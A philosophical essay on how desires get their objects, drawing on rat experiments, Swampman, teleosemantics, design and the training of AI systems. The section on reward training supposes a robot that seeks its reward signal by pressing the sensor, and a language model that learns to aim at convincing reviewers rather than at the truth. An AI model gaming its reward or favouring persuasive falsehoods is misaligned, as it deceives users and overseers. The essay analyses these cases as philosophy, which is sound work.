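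The experiment cannot show which of these theories is right, since the rat's behaviour is consistent with all of them. It does show that they pick out different states, because something can be capable of rewarding an animal well before the animal will work for it.

### Salt that the rats had only found disgusting

Laboratory rats get enough sodium from their food and normally avoid strong salt solutions. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes what happens when they need sodium for the first time. In an experiment by Handal, sodium-depleted rats licked vigorously within seconds of first tasting a solution of table salt, even at a concentration rats usually avoid. They did the same with sodium bicarbonate but hardly licked potassium chloride or calcium chloride, so they were responding to the sodium. In another experiment, rats that had learned to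 press a bar for water were depleted of sodium, and the bar then gave them salt solution instead. Within ten minutes they were pressing far more than other rats, long before they could have drunk enough to make up much of the shortage.

Krieckhaus and Wolf (1968) removed the chance to taste any salt during the test. They trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever. Three groups got solutions of different sodium salts, and the others got potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. The experimenters then depleted all six groups of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked, and gave them back the lever, which now delivered nothing. The rats that had got sodium from it pressed two to three times more than the others. Two further groups, one trained with table salt and the other with water, were not depleted, and they pressed no more than the depleted rats that had never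 got sodium from the lever.

According to Spector, the rats seemed to remember how they had obtained sodium. A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas makes this doubtful. In outline, one group of rats had to press a lever to get salt water but got plain water without pressing. For the other group, this was reversed. When the experimenters depleted the rats of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Rats that had received more salt water during training pressed more, whether or not pressing had produced it. The blog post suggests that being in a cage they associated with salt made the rats generally excited, and that the lever was the obvious thing to act on. If so, they were not pressing it to get salt.

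In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) squirted a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the mouths of 12 rats whenever a certain metal lever came out of the wall with a sound. A second lever was paired with sugar water and a third with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, and the next day they showed them the levers without any liquid.

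The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pushed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. The rats tasted the solution again only later that day, and then they licked their paws and put out their tongues as they do for sweet things. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the lever, again before retasting the strong solution.

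Robinson and Berridge explain this with a formula in which a cue's present value is r + log κ + γV. The term r is the value the animal has learned, κ represents the present state of its body and brain, and γV is the value of what comes next, discounted for delay. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the salt lever keeps its negative value. If r is −2, nothing further is coming, and depletion raises log κ to 5, the lever's value rises to 3 with no new learning. As stated, the formula does not explain why depletion affected the salt lever and not the sugar lever, so κ would have to depend on which taste the lever predicts.

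Robinson and Berridge's sample was small, and they accept that earlier training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a lever as attractive. But Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, found a similar effect with places. Their rats had drunk salt solution in one compartment and water in another. The rats preferred the salt compartment when they were short of sodium, even though there was nothing there to drink, and the water compartment when they were not.

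It is less certain how far the rat's appetite for salt is inborn. Ordinary rat food contains some salt, and a laboratory rat may at times have been slightly short of it, so it could have learned something about salt and its need for it before any experiment began. *Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite* reports that aldosterone, a hormone connected with salt shortage, did not make rats drink more salt water if it had been constantly available to them since birth. The hormone increased their drinking only if they had first spent some time without salt water. This suggests that its effect depends on learning, though these rats were not short of sodium, and their blood sodium rose slightly.

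The depleted rats could have wanted a salty taste, sodium, or a normal level of sodium in the blood. Rats treat the taste of lithium almost exactly like that of sodium, so lithium raises the same question as the artificial sweetener in Ella's drink. Papineau's theory suggests that the rats wanted to swallow sodium, because doing so benefited their ancestors. On Dretske's theory, lithium would also satisfy them if its taste reinforced what they did. Russell's answer would depend on what calms them. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Rowland, 2023) discusses whether the amount of sodium that animals take matches their bodily need. If they regularly drank much more than they needed, the end of the shortage would probably not be what calms them.

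These experiments count against the idea that an animal can want only what it has already found rewarding, because the rats had learned nothing good about the very salty solution. Dretske can accept this, since his definition requires no past reward. The results are also consistent with Augustine's principle, because the rats knew the taste of salt and only had to discover that it could be pleasant. The results fit Schroeder's theory too, if the lever brought back a memory of saltiness.

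It is less clear that the rats at the salt lever had a desire in the ordinary sense. During training, the salt had arrived whatever they did, so gnawing the lever was not a way to get it. Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks partly for this reason. They mean a cue's pull on an animal, which need not involve any idea of how to get what the cue predicts.

### Shortages with no recognisable remedy

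Rats fed a diet without thiamine, or vitamin B1, become ill. Paul Rozin's experiments in the 1960s suggested that these rats come to dislike their old food and prefer almost anything new. That would explain why, when given a choice of foods, they often end up eating one that contains thiamine, even if they don't want thiamine itself.

Rozin and Rodgers separated the two explanations by adding thiamine to the old food and leaving it out of the new one. The rats chose the new food at first and took three or four days to go back to the old. Rats short of two other B vitamins also preferred new food, and so did rats that had already recovered. An essay published by the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior credits Rozin with showing that a learned avoidance of certain tastes produces the effect. But avoidance may not fully explain it. In later experiments, deficient rats given a particular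 taste as they recovered came to prefer it both to tastes they associated with being ill and to new ones.

Theories of desire disagree about what a thiamine-deficient rat wants. On Dretske's account, it seems to want thiamine, since recovering strengthens its preference for whatever it ate beforehand. Russell's theory gives the same answer if thiamine is what finally settles the rat. A function theorist need not agree, because the mechanism that drives the rat away from its old food also works for other vitamins, and presumably spread because changing diet often helped sick animals. Its most immediate function is to get the rat to eat something different, which the rat does even when the new food doesn't help.

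The function theorist's answer fits the rats' first choices better. It also implies an important difference between thiamine and salt. Sodium-depleted rats respond to sodium as soon as they taste it, but nothing in the thiamine experiments suggests that a deficient rat can pick out the vitamin. An animal can reliably get what it needs without ever having wanted it, so getting it is not enough to show what the animal wanted.

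Protein may lie somewhere between the two. In *Protein Appetite Drives Macronutrient-Related Differences in Ventral Tegmental Area Neural Activity* (2021), experimenters moved well-fed rats to a diet low in protein. A week later, the rats had a choice between two familiar drinks, one containing casein, a milk protein, and the other a carbohydrate. They licked more for the casein, even though they had drunk neither since the change of diet. But when only one drink was available at a time, they licked equally for both and started equally quickly. A small difference appeared after another week of experience with the drinks. The early preference resembles the salt result, but the rats may have learned quickly from their first few licks during the test.

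Iron deficiency can make people crave ice, even though ice supplies no iron. They may chew trays of it, but the craving usually fades when they take iron. Much of the evidence comes from doctors' case reports and questionnaires, which cannot show how the deficiency causes the craving.

On Dretske's account and the account in terms of beliefs about means, iron-deficient patients who crave ice do want ice, as they themselves say. Russell's theory would more naturally be read as implying that they want iron and mistake this for wanting ice, as the jilted traveller failed to recognise his wish for revenge. Ice quiets them only briefly, whereas iron ends the craving. But iron ends it by removing its cause, much as a drug might take away a rat's hunger without giving the rat what it wanted.

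Function-based theories have more trouble. If the craving is a by-product of the deficiency and has no history of helping anyone, it has no function of its own that could determine its object. If it comes from a damaged system whose function is to make people look for iron, the theory might imply that they want iron, but there is no good evidence of such a system. A defender of Millikan or Papineau would do best to say that the patient has an ordinary idea of ice, which gets its content from its other uses, and that the deficiency makes her want what that idea represents. This correctly makes ice the object of her craving, but the craving's own function then does very little to explain why.

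### Butlin and Matthen on hunger

Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, argues that hunger is a basic drive, and that experiments on incentive learning show that drives and desires influence action differently. Matthen disagrees in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, and takes Butlin to mean that hunger acts less directly than a desire, by changing what the animal finds rewarding. On this reading of Butlin, hunger makes a rat's first meal of a new food more rewarding. The rat learns from the meal that the food is worth having when it is hungry, and only then has a desire that makes it press a lever for the food.

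Matthen holds that hunger is itself an underived desire to eat, meaning that the animal does not reach it by reasoning from another desire. He defines desire in two ways. The first definition is that a desire represents an outcome in a way that, without help from any other state, gives a person a reason, or an animal a motivation, to bring it about. The second, adapted from Schroeder, is that a desire makes an outcome a reward that the animal can learn from. Matthen assumes that the two definitions mostly cover the same states.

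Matthen supports the first definition with the case of someone who has had only coffee since seven and is hungry at one o'clock. Normally she notices her hunger and eats. If she is absorbed in a difficult paper, she may not notice it, and it has no effect on what she does. If she is due at an examination, she notices it but decides to wait. Matthen argues that a reflex or a compulsion would not depend on her awareness and her other reasons like this. Similarly, his dog eats what is in its bowl without knowing that food restores its energy, but will wait for permission if someone has trained it to.

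Matthen also rejects the idea that people eat to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, because hunger can be pleasant before a feast. He imagines an animal that is always hungry and eats as continuously as it breathes. Eating never reduces its hunger, but hunger still makes it eat. Like the brain-damaged animal that stays hungry however much it eats, this animal counts against Russell's view.

Matthen also denies that hunger is simply a signal that the body is short of energy. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell something delicious, or when they believe, even wrongly, that their last meal was small. In the 1960s, Stanley Schachter and his colleagues studied air crew who had flown west across the Atlantic and not eaten for hours. The lighter ones wanted to eat when they landed, but the heavier ones did not if it wasn't a local mealtime. Schachter thought that overweight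 people had difficulty telling real hunger from outside cues. Later researchers have found that his work does not adequately explain obesity. Matthen replies to Schachter that appetite is supposed to use outside cues, because eating ahead of need helps keep the body's energy stores steady. He concludes that the function of the system behind hunger is to maintain those stores, although hunger itself is a desire to eat.

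The salt and incentive learning experiments pose a problem for Matthen's first definition. If hunger were by itself a desire to eat, a hungry rat that knew a lever brought food should press it more, even if it had eaten that food only when full. Balleine's rats did not press more. Matthen's example of the dog doesn't solve this problem, because the dog has eaten from its bowl when hungry many times. The food is also right in front of it, which makes eating from the bowl more like opening the flap than like pressing the lever.

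Matthen could reply that the rat wants to eat but does not realise that this food would satisfy its hunger. A hungry visitor at a dinner may likewise ignore a dish of seaweed because she takes it for decoration. Unlike her, the rat has already eaten the food. Perhaps it has no general idea of food that covers everything it has eaten, and judges by taste instead, as the results with weak sugar water suggest. That would explain why it does not press the lever, but it would also mean that the rat's hunger does not represent *eating* in a form that the rat can combine with what it knows about levers.

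Butlin's argument also has a gap. Hunger changed how often the rats opened the flap, without any further learning, and sodium depletion immediately transformed their response to a lever. So drives can affect behaviour directly, at least close to the food or to something that signals it. Butlin can answer that this is a simpler kind of approach behaviour, and Dickinson and Nicholas's result supports him, since depletion made rats press a lever that had never brought them salt. But a philosopher who thinks the scratching of Anscombe's dog shows that it wants the meat behind the door will not accept that only behaviour guided by knowledge of means shows desire.

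Butlin and Matthen disagree less than their titles suggest. Butlin's claim that hunger changes what is rewarding is nearly the same as Matthen's second definition of desire. The experiments show that a state can meet this definition before it meets the first. Butlin seems right that a rat's hunger needs incentive learning before it can guide a plan to get a particular food. Matthen's account is more convincing for adult humans, who know that almost any food will help and can act on that knowledge in a strange city, although even they have had a lifetime of eating when hungry. The blog post mentions children who become grumpy after missing a meal and discover how hungry they were only when they take a bite.

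### How familiar the object must be

The dispute raises the question of how familiar one must be with a thing to want it, which Uku Tooming takes up in *Being Familiar with What One Wants* (2020). The rats that ran to the salt lever were familiar with salt but had never enjoyed the solution the lever signalled. If they wanted salt, an animal can want something before finding out that it is good. Handal's rats had probably never tasted a pure salt solution, yet they recognised what they needed within seconds. It is much harder to say whether they wanted sodium before the first lick, since a rat searching for a taste it has never experienced might behave just like a restless one.

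People can want something they know only from a description. Someone who has never tried a durian can want to taste one because a friend has told her about its smell. She may hate it when she tries it, but she still wanted it. To want something, a person seems to need only a way of thinking about it that can guide what she does. She doesn't need to have encountered it before or to know how she will feel when she gets it.

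The newborn has no description or memory of milk. She sucks when something touches her lips. Sucking, like opening the flap, happens so close to the food that it may need no earlier experience of being fed. If babies resemble rats in this respect, her hunger could not yet make her work for milk from a distance, even if she had a way to get it. Once she has fed while hungry, she has had the experience the rats needed, and she may begin to cry for a bottle across the room.

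## Whether a desire's object depends on its history: selection, learning, design and training

A newborn has no personal history with milk before her first feed. If her hunger has the function of getting milk, it has that function because of what hunger did for her ancestors. A critic can therefore ask what her hunger would be for if she had no ancestors, and whether anything else could give it an object.

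### A man with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical duplicate of himself. Nobody designed this Swampman or copied him from Davidson. He has no parents and has never learned anything, but he talks and behaves just as Davidson would.

Suppose Davidson was thirsty at the time. Swampman's brain is then in the same state, so he walks to the nearest tap and drinks. But his thirst has no history of getting anyone to drink, so on a historical definition it has no function. The theories of Millikan and Papineau therefore seem to imply that he neither wants water nor believes there is any in the tap.

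Many people find this incredible. Other theories that allow unrecognised objects avoid this conclusion. Water would quiet Swampman, so Russell would say that he wants it. Water would also reinforce his going to the tap, so he has a basic desire for it by Dretske's definition, although Dretske's account of belief depends on what an animal has learned.

The Swampman example is less striking with a baby. A chance duplicate of a hungry newborn would fret and suck as the real one does, but we might well be unsure whether she wanted milk, since we can be unsure about the real newborn too. We are more confident that Swampman wants water, probably because he could say so and could find several ways of getting it. Those are facts about what he can do now, which suggests that people do not ordinarily consider someone's history when they decide what that person wants.

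### Three replies

Neander argued that Swampman's appearance misleads us. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye exists without a history of selection, so we are used to inferring from an eye's structure that it is for seeing. Swampman's eyes have that structure but no such history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could accept this about his eyes and still insist that he has thoughts. Many philosophers also believe that conscious experience depends only on the present state of the brain. If so, Swampman can experience red. When he does, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this seeming already has content.

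Dretske denied that experience depends only on what is in the head at the time. Neander and Papineau have instead held that a creature could have experiences about nothing. Swampman might then have a dry, nagging feeling that makes him go to the tap but is not a desire for water. Husserl thought some drives might be mere sensations of this kind, so the suggestion is less strange than it sounds. It is harder to accept that Swampman's apparent wish to finish an article on metaphor is only a sensation.

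Millikan and Neander also compare wanting with water. In 1700, people could easily have supposed that there might be water without H2O, but they would have been wrong, because water is H2O. Likewise, we can easily suppose that Swampman has desires, but if desires are by nature states with a certain history, he has none. Some kinds of thing do depend on history. For example, a chance duplicate of a woman's daughter would not be her daughter, however much she looked and felt like one. The comparison shows that our judgement about Swampman could be mistaken, but to show that it is, we would need an independent reason to think that having a desire depends on history, as being someone's daughter does and having a headache seems not to.

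Papineau concedes more in his reply, allowing that Swampman might have desires. But he says that teleosemantics is a theory of what desires are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that this is incompatible with what the theory is meant to explain, namely what content consists in. If wanting water just *is* being in a state with the right history, nothing could want water without that history.

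Other critics argue that there are, or might be, real cases like Swampman. Every inherited trait must have had a first appearance. The first animal with a mutation that gave it an appetite for salt would have had no ancestors that had it. It would be odd if its descendants wanted salt and it did not, when it ran to the same salt and licked it in the same way. A function theorist could reply that the mutation altered an older system for finding food, which already had functions, but could not say this about Swampman.

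### Functions without history

Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining functions without reference to the past. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Nanay applies this to the representations that guide action most directly. If we extend it to desire, Swampman's thirst has the function of getting him to drink, because drinking would help him survive. His thirst can therefore be for water from the moment he comes into existence.

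The difficulty is that too many effects of a desire can contribute to fitness. If wanting a cup of tea kept a man at home when a runaway bus would otherwise have hit him, the desire would contribute to his fitness, but his desire is still for tea. Gualtiero Piccinini's theory excludes such accidents by counting only regular contributions to an organism's goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. But to decide what is regular, we may have to look at a population that extends into the past, and Swampman belongs to no population. Piccinini's theory makes functions less dependent on history, but not wholly independent of it.

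*Norms of Intentionality* suggests that something has a purpose if it persists because it does some good. Swampman's heart keeps him alive by pumping blood, and this keeps the heart pumping, so pumping blood could be its purpose. The paper's other example is Sally, who thinks she loves her family but hates them. One year, extra work stops her from going home for the holidays. She is happier and gets more done, and working through the holidays becomes a habit, although every year she tells herself she will go home the next. The paper claims that staying at work had the function of helping her avoid her family even the first time, when it happened by chance.

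Sally resembles Russell's jilted traveller, but her example is more convincing as a case of someone who acquires a purpose without noticing than as a case of someone who wanted to avoid her family all along. By the third or fourth year, a historical theory can explain the acquired purpose too. If she did want to avoid her family all along, she probably wanted this before the extra work arrived, since she already hated them, and that desire cannot get its object from a habit that did not yet exist.

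### Wanting a telephone

In 1880 a shopkeeper hears about the telephone and wants one. None of her ancestors wanted a telephone, so natural selection cannot have acted on this desire. Millikan answers that the desire has a derived function, as a new pattern on a chameleon's skin does.

The shopkeeper's brain contains systems that survived because they formed desires suited to people's circumstances and then helped to fulfil them. In her circumstances they form a desire for a telephone, and this desire is supposed to help by getting her one.

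To explain how people come to have ideas of new things, Millikan proposes that we inherit mechanisms for learning to recognise things of various kinds, such as faces. When the mechanism for faces is applied to a new neighbour's face, it acquires the purpose of recognising that neighbour. A mechanism for learning about tools might do the same for telephones. This explanation would fit someone who had seen a telephone better than it fits the shopkeeper, who has only a description and must build her idea from ones she already has, such as those of a voice and a distance.

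Learning provides another source of functions. Suppose the shopkeeper gets her telephone and finds that she can order flour without walking to the mill. This success makes her more likely to order by telephone again. Papineau and Dretske allow that learning of this kind can confer functions. Justin Garson argues that even the survival of some connections in the brain at the expense of others should count as selection, although nothing is copied.

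A learned function requires an earlier success, so it cannot explain what the shopkeeper wanted when she first heard about telephones. A derived function can explain this, but it requires a producing system that already has functions. Swampman's systems have none, so his new desires can get objects only from learning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (machine learning), report that Shea accepts this result. On Shea's view, a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but they can acquire it once he starts interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results. After drinking water a few times, for example, he might come to want water. An awkward consequence is that neither he nor anyone else would notice when this change took place.

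The two sources can also give a desire different functions. Suppose the shopkeeper hardly uses her telephone, and her neighbours' admiration keeps her wanting the latest model. Her desire's derived function is to get her a telephone, but its learned function might be to win admiration, which she would deny wanting. A theorist could say that she has two desires, or that learning explains only why her desire for a telephone has lasted. The second view seems better unless admiration also guides her choices, for example if she loses interest in the telephone when nobody is there to see it.

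### Maps, gauges and their makers

A car's fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. The needle responds to the height of a float, and if the float sticks, the gauge may show a full tank when the tank is empty. We say that the gauge is wrong, rather than right about the float, because its maker meant it to show how much petrol there was. No history of selection seems necessary, since the first fuel gauge could have been wrong on its first day.

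*Norms of Intentionality* argues that makers' purposes also determine whether something describes the world or sets out how the world is to be. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and gets some streets wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan that keeps most of Eugene as it is but changes a few streets. By coincidence, the drawings are identical. Where they differ from the city, Joe's map is mistaken, but José's plan is not, because the streets are supposed to change to match it. As with the detective's and the shopper's lists, nothing in the paper or the ink makes one drawing a map and the other a plan.

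This helps the function theorist somewhat with Swampman, since it shows that physically identical things can differ in content because of how they came about. But drawings do nothing until someone uses them, whereas Swampman uses his own states, and a critic can say that this is the difference that matters. Use can even change what an artefact is for. Suppose a photograph of North America at night shows the lights of its cities, but Seattle is dark because of a power cut. The dark patch does not make it a bad photograph, but if people used it as a map of the cities, it would be wrong about Seattle.

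Design cannot fully explain content, because a designer must already have intentions, which themselves have content. If every purpose came from a designer's intention, we would need another designer to explain the first designer's intentions, and so on forever. A naturalistic explanation of content must therefore appeal to some purposes that nobody intended.

### Plantinga's design plan

In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Plantinga argues that an organ works properly only if it works as a designer intended, and that selection alone cannot replace the designer. He distinguishes a thing's purpose from its design plan, which specifies how it is supposed to work. If he builds a refrigerator to stay at 33 degrees Fahrenheit, but designs it so badly that its temperature varies between 70 and 85, it works according to plan but fails to achieve its purpose.

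Plantinga's main argument against historical theories is a thought experiment. A dictator orders scientists to give members of a persecuted group a mutation that ruins their sight. They see little except a uniform green, and opening their eyes causes severe pain. The dictator's followers then kill members of the group who do not have the mutation, so after some generations the damaged eyes are common. A historical theory seems to imply that these eyes have the function of causing pain and seeing green, and that they are working properly. He thinks this is absurd.

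Graham, in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, replies that Plantinga's own theory has the same implication. The scientists redesigned the victims' eyes, so the eyes work properly according to the new plan and badly according to the old one. Plantinga accepts that a refrigerator turned into a food warmer acquires a new plan in the same way. Graham then changes the example so that a burst of radiation, rather than a scientist's design, causes the mutation. A historical theory can still explain why the eyes seem broken, because human eyes evolved for seeing and these cannot see. If the killing goes on for long enough, the eyes may acquire a further function, but this does not make them good at the old one.

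This answer is convincing, and it does not require us to approve of the new function or to think that the victims are healthy. Being healthy is different from functioning properly, even in harmless cases. Graham mentions Michael Tooley's example of a virus that destroys a cell mechanism that causes ageing. The infected man is healthier than before, but his cells no longer work as they were supposed to.

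Graham concludes that design and selection are both sources of purpose. A breeder can combine them. Shepherds have bred collies to round up sheep, probably by building on a tendency to chase that helped the dogs' wild ancestors catch prey. If the chasing now has both functions, it is unclear whether a collie that circles a flock wants to catch a sheep or to keep the flock together. Recent selection suggests that it wants to keep the flock together, and so does the fact that a good collie is content to leave the sheep unharmed.

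Selection can give something a function only if earlier things of its kind performed that function. An inventor, however, can build a machine to do something no machine has ever done, and that remains its function even if it never succeeds. A designer could therefore give a creature a desire that had never led to its object. Believers may suppose that God gave people religious longing in this way.

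### Ends that nothing inside represents

A drinks machine's purpose is to dispense drinks when someone pays. Each part contributes to this, but no part need represent a drink, and nobody would say that the machine wants to dispense one. *Norms of Intentionality* describes such machines as having jobs but no attitudes such as desires. So an item can have a designed end that nothing in it represents, just as Millikan's hoverfly has the purpose of following a rule that it does not represent.

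The people who use a thing may not represent its purpose either. The paper describes an imaginary society that washes with a substance to become pure in the eyes of its gods. The substance happens to kill bacteria, and people keep using it because those who do fall ill less often. The paper suggests that killing bacteria is one of the substance's purposes, although nobody has heard of bacteria. If there are no gods, this may describe what the substance is for better than its users would.

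None of this makes the substance or the drinks machine an agent with an unrecognised desire. A desire requires a state inside the agent that has the function of bringing something about and guides the agent's behaviour accordingly. A designer could try to build such a state into a machine, but the designer's goal for the whole machine does not automatically become the object of any of its states.

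### Training as a source of functions

The internal states of a modern AI system arise through training, and nobody builds them one by one. A large language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, is a network of simple units with adjustable connections, which engineers train on enormous amounts of text. Landau and Keren compare these models with Swampman because the models did not evolve, so a theory that relied only on biological evolution could not explain how their states had content. But the comparison is limited, because Swampman has no history, whereas a language model has a long history of training, each step of which helped to make the model what it is.

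In the first stage of training, a language model receives part of a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's connections to reduce the error. This is more like an animal's learning from feedback than like natural selection, since the program usually changes a single network and does not produce rival copies and discard the losers. Theorists such as Papineau and Dretske already allow learning to confer functions, so they would need a special reason to deny that this kind of training can do so.

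Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in holding that training determines what counts as success for a model. In the first stage of training, the text-only models he considers succeed by predicting the words people are likely to write. Suppose a model completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and the government then moves the capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is still a success if the model's task is to predict likely words, but it is now a mistake if the task is to say what the capital is. The first stage supports only the first description of the task, because a false sentence that people often write would have strengthened the model's connections just as a true one would.

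Many models go through a further stage, in which human reviewers see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers, and use the scores to adjust the language model. Williams points out that reviewers judge what the answers *mean*, so this stage could make the facts about Poland relevant to the model's success. He concludes that there is a real possibility that a model trained only on text represents cities and not just their names.

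Besides a history of success, the model must contain something that explains the success. Williams discusses experiments by Merullo and colleagues on how some models name capitals. At certain layers, the network adds a particular set of numbers, or vector, to its pattern of activity, and this turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it often pushed the model towards the right capital, such as "Beijing" for China or "Mogadishu" for Somalia. In 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. So the way the model relates countries to capitals seems to help produce its answers, though the experiment cannot show whether the relation is between places or only between words.

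### Objections to the training account

A resemblance between a model and the world may be accidental or indirect. In some language models, words for similar colours tend to produce similar patterns of activity. But people also use these words in similar ways, so the patterns may reflect only how the words are used. Landau and Keren add that larger networks offer more chances for accidental matches, and cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that many apparent similarities between different models disappeared when they allowed for this. These are good reasons to doubt that a match shows what a state represents. They also make a theory based on function more attractive, since it requires showing that the match helped the model succeed.

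Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that representation requires neither a history nor success. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that stays reliable when conditions vary a little, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. In his example, someone who uses a map of Toronto with the compass the wrong way round gets lost every time, but she is still using a map of Toronto. This seems right, but a printed map gets its content from its maker, however she uses it, so the example does not show that a state could have content without any history of success.

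Yetman limits his account to states that describe how things are, and it could not easily cover desires. A state can carry information about a cup on the table, but a desire to have the cup in the sink need not carry information about a cup in the sink, because the cup may never be there. Something else has to connect the desire with its object, and an obvious candidate is a history in which similar states produced the desired result. The case for history is therefore stronger for desires than for perceptions.

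Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that teleosemantics can explain how anything first comes to represent, because such theories use notions that apply only to systems already organised to use representations. Dretske, for example, explains how a state acquires the function of indicating something through learning, but an animal can learn in this way only if its brain already has suitable connections. A function theorist can reply that these connections need not represent anything beforehand. An untrained network already passes signals from input to output, much as a muscle can contract before it has the function of pumping blood. Wu's stronger objection is to ask whether training produces states that a model uses because of what they are about, or only very complicated summaries of the patterns in its data. Showing that training confers functions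 does not answer this question, since a drinks machine also has functions but does not use states because of what they are about.

### What a system trained by reward aims at

Suppose engineers want a robot to clear dirty cups from an office. They put a pressure sensor in the sink, and whenever something lands on it, the sensor sends a reward signal and a program strengthens the connections in the robot's network that led the robot to put it there. Every cup used in training is blue. The engineers then switch off the program and put the robot to work, and it carries a blue hat to the sink and ignores a white cup. The robot might be aiming at the reward signal, at clearing away cups as the engineers intended, or at moving blue things, which always accompanied reward in training.

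There is a good case that the robot wants the reward signal, because its connections survived only if they led to it. But by the same reasoning, every evolved desire would be a desire for reproduction, and the same objection applies. If the engineers used one signal to train the robot to clear cups and to close windows, what it wants could no longer explain why it goes to the sink on one occasion and to the window on another. It also seems wrong to identify what an animal wants with the process that strengthens its behaviour. Dretske says that a hungry rat wants food, not the activity in its brain that makes food rewarding.

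The signal would be a better candidate for the object of the robot's desire if the robot had found several ways of producing it. If it sometimes pressed the sensor with its arm during training, clearing cups would explain only part of its success. If it also recognised new ways to set the sensor off and chose whichever was easiest, there would be a strong case that it wanted the signal, or at least pressure on the sensor.

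The engineers' goal is certainly the purpose of the robot as a whole. It is less clear whether any state inside the robot has that goal as its object, since the engineers did not design those states and may not know what they do. Their goal affected training by leading them to put a sensor in the sink, and the sensor registers weight, not cups. The goal could have a more direct effect if they trained fifty robots and kept only those that cleared cups properly. Whether a robot's connections survived would then have depended on whether it moved cups.

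Blueness made no such difference, because a white cup would have set off the sensor too. In the same way, the fact that sweet food was eaten before 1800 is irrelevant to why people like it. But the robot's cameras and connections may have come to respond only to blue. On Neander's theory of perception, the state that picks out cups might then represent something blue. The robot's aim could still be to get objects into the sink, and it could be ignoring the white cup because it fails to detect it.

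If the robot could detect the white cup but still left it on the table, this explanation would fail, and it would be natural to say that the robot wants blue things in the sink, whatever its training rewarded. A function theorist may be right that the robot is not doing what it is supposed to do, but its present dispositions are a better guide to which objects it will pick up tomorrow.

The theories also differ on whether the robot could keep its basic desires after the engineers switched off the training program. On Dretske's definition, a basic desire makes some result reinforcing, and nothing reinforces the robot's behaviour any more. This implies that the robot has no basic desires in the office, even if it had some in training and behaves in just the same way. Papineau's theory avoids this odd conclusion, because past selection can give a state a purpose even after selection has stopped.

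On a historical theory, the best candidate for the robot's aim is whatever determined its reward, which in this case was weight in the sink. This matches the engineers' goal only as far as their sensor and later tests could distinguish cups from other things. Language models raise the same problem, since the reviewers whose choices train the reward model cannot check every fact. Truth affected the model's score when reviewers could tell true answers from false ones, but a false answer that convinced them scored as well as a true one. In those cases, the history of training gives us no reason to say that the model aims at truth rather than at being convincing.

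## What function-based content means for theories of mental representation

If a state's function fixes what it is about, a person can be in that state without knowing what it is about. This is unsurprising for much of what the brain does. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) describes someone walking down a street. Her brain tracks the path and the people around her, and adjusts her steps so that she doesn't run into a man staring at his phone. She could report very little of this. It is much less obvious that a person can have a desire whose object she could not report.

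### Unconscious wishes

Freud distinguished ordinary reasoning from "primary process" thinking, which he thought develops earlier and continues alongside it. Primary process thinking has no past or future, does not distinguish what is real from what isn't, and tolerates contradictions. Davidson's theory of mind seems to exclude it, because he held that states have content only if we can interpret them as belonging to a largely rational mind. He allowed for unconscious reasons by dividing the mind into parts, each with its own rational set of beliefs and desires, but Freud never thought the unconscious was rational in that way.

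In *Phantasy and Wish*, Brakel (2002) answers Davidson with Millikan's theory, on which a toad can represent a bug even though toads do not reason. Brakel argues that phantasies and wishes can likewise have content without being rational. A belief helps an animal when it is true now, whereas a phantasy, she proposes, helps when what it represents happens only later and the phantasy has served as practice. For example, puppies that pretend to fight have no enemy now but may face one later. Wishes also differ from desires. To fulfil a desire to dominate its rivals, an animal needs true beliefs about how to beat them, but it can fulfil a *wish* to dominate them by winning a mock fight against a friend.

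Play probably has some such function, so this is a fair reply to Davidson, but it is less clear that the function settles what a phantasy is about. Brakel's conditions mention what the phantasy represents, so we can apply them only if we already have a content in mind. A puppy chasing a ball gets practice for both catching rabbits and running away from bigger dogs. Brakel would need a reason to say that it imagines the first rather than the second. An anonymous reviewer also objected that her account does not cover typical Freudian phantasies, such as Oedipal ones. Brakel replied that these might have another function, perhaps to provide material for creative thought. That might explain why people have such phantasies, but not why one of them is about a parent.

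Lacking rationality is also different from lacking awareness. A child pretending to be a dinosaur will say so if asked, so Brakel's account does not show that people have desires they know nothing about.

A better test is a man who works against a colleague and sincerely denies envying him. A biologist who tells us only that the man has a mechanism for holding back rivals has identified a biological purpose, but not yet a desire. If he forgets to pass on the colleague's messages, votes against promoting him, and praises weaker candidates, each only when he believes it will harm the colleague, then he is probably in a state that combines with his beliefs as desires do. A function theorist can then explain what makes that state a desire for the colleague to fail. The evidence that he is in such a state comes from his behaviour, and his evolutionary history could not replace that evidence.

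### Wanting something under a description

Oedipus wanted to strike a stranger, not knowing that the man was his father. Function seems too coarse to capture how he thought of the man, because any process that led him to strike the stranger also led him to strike his father.

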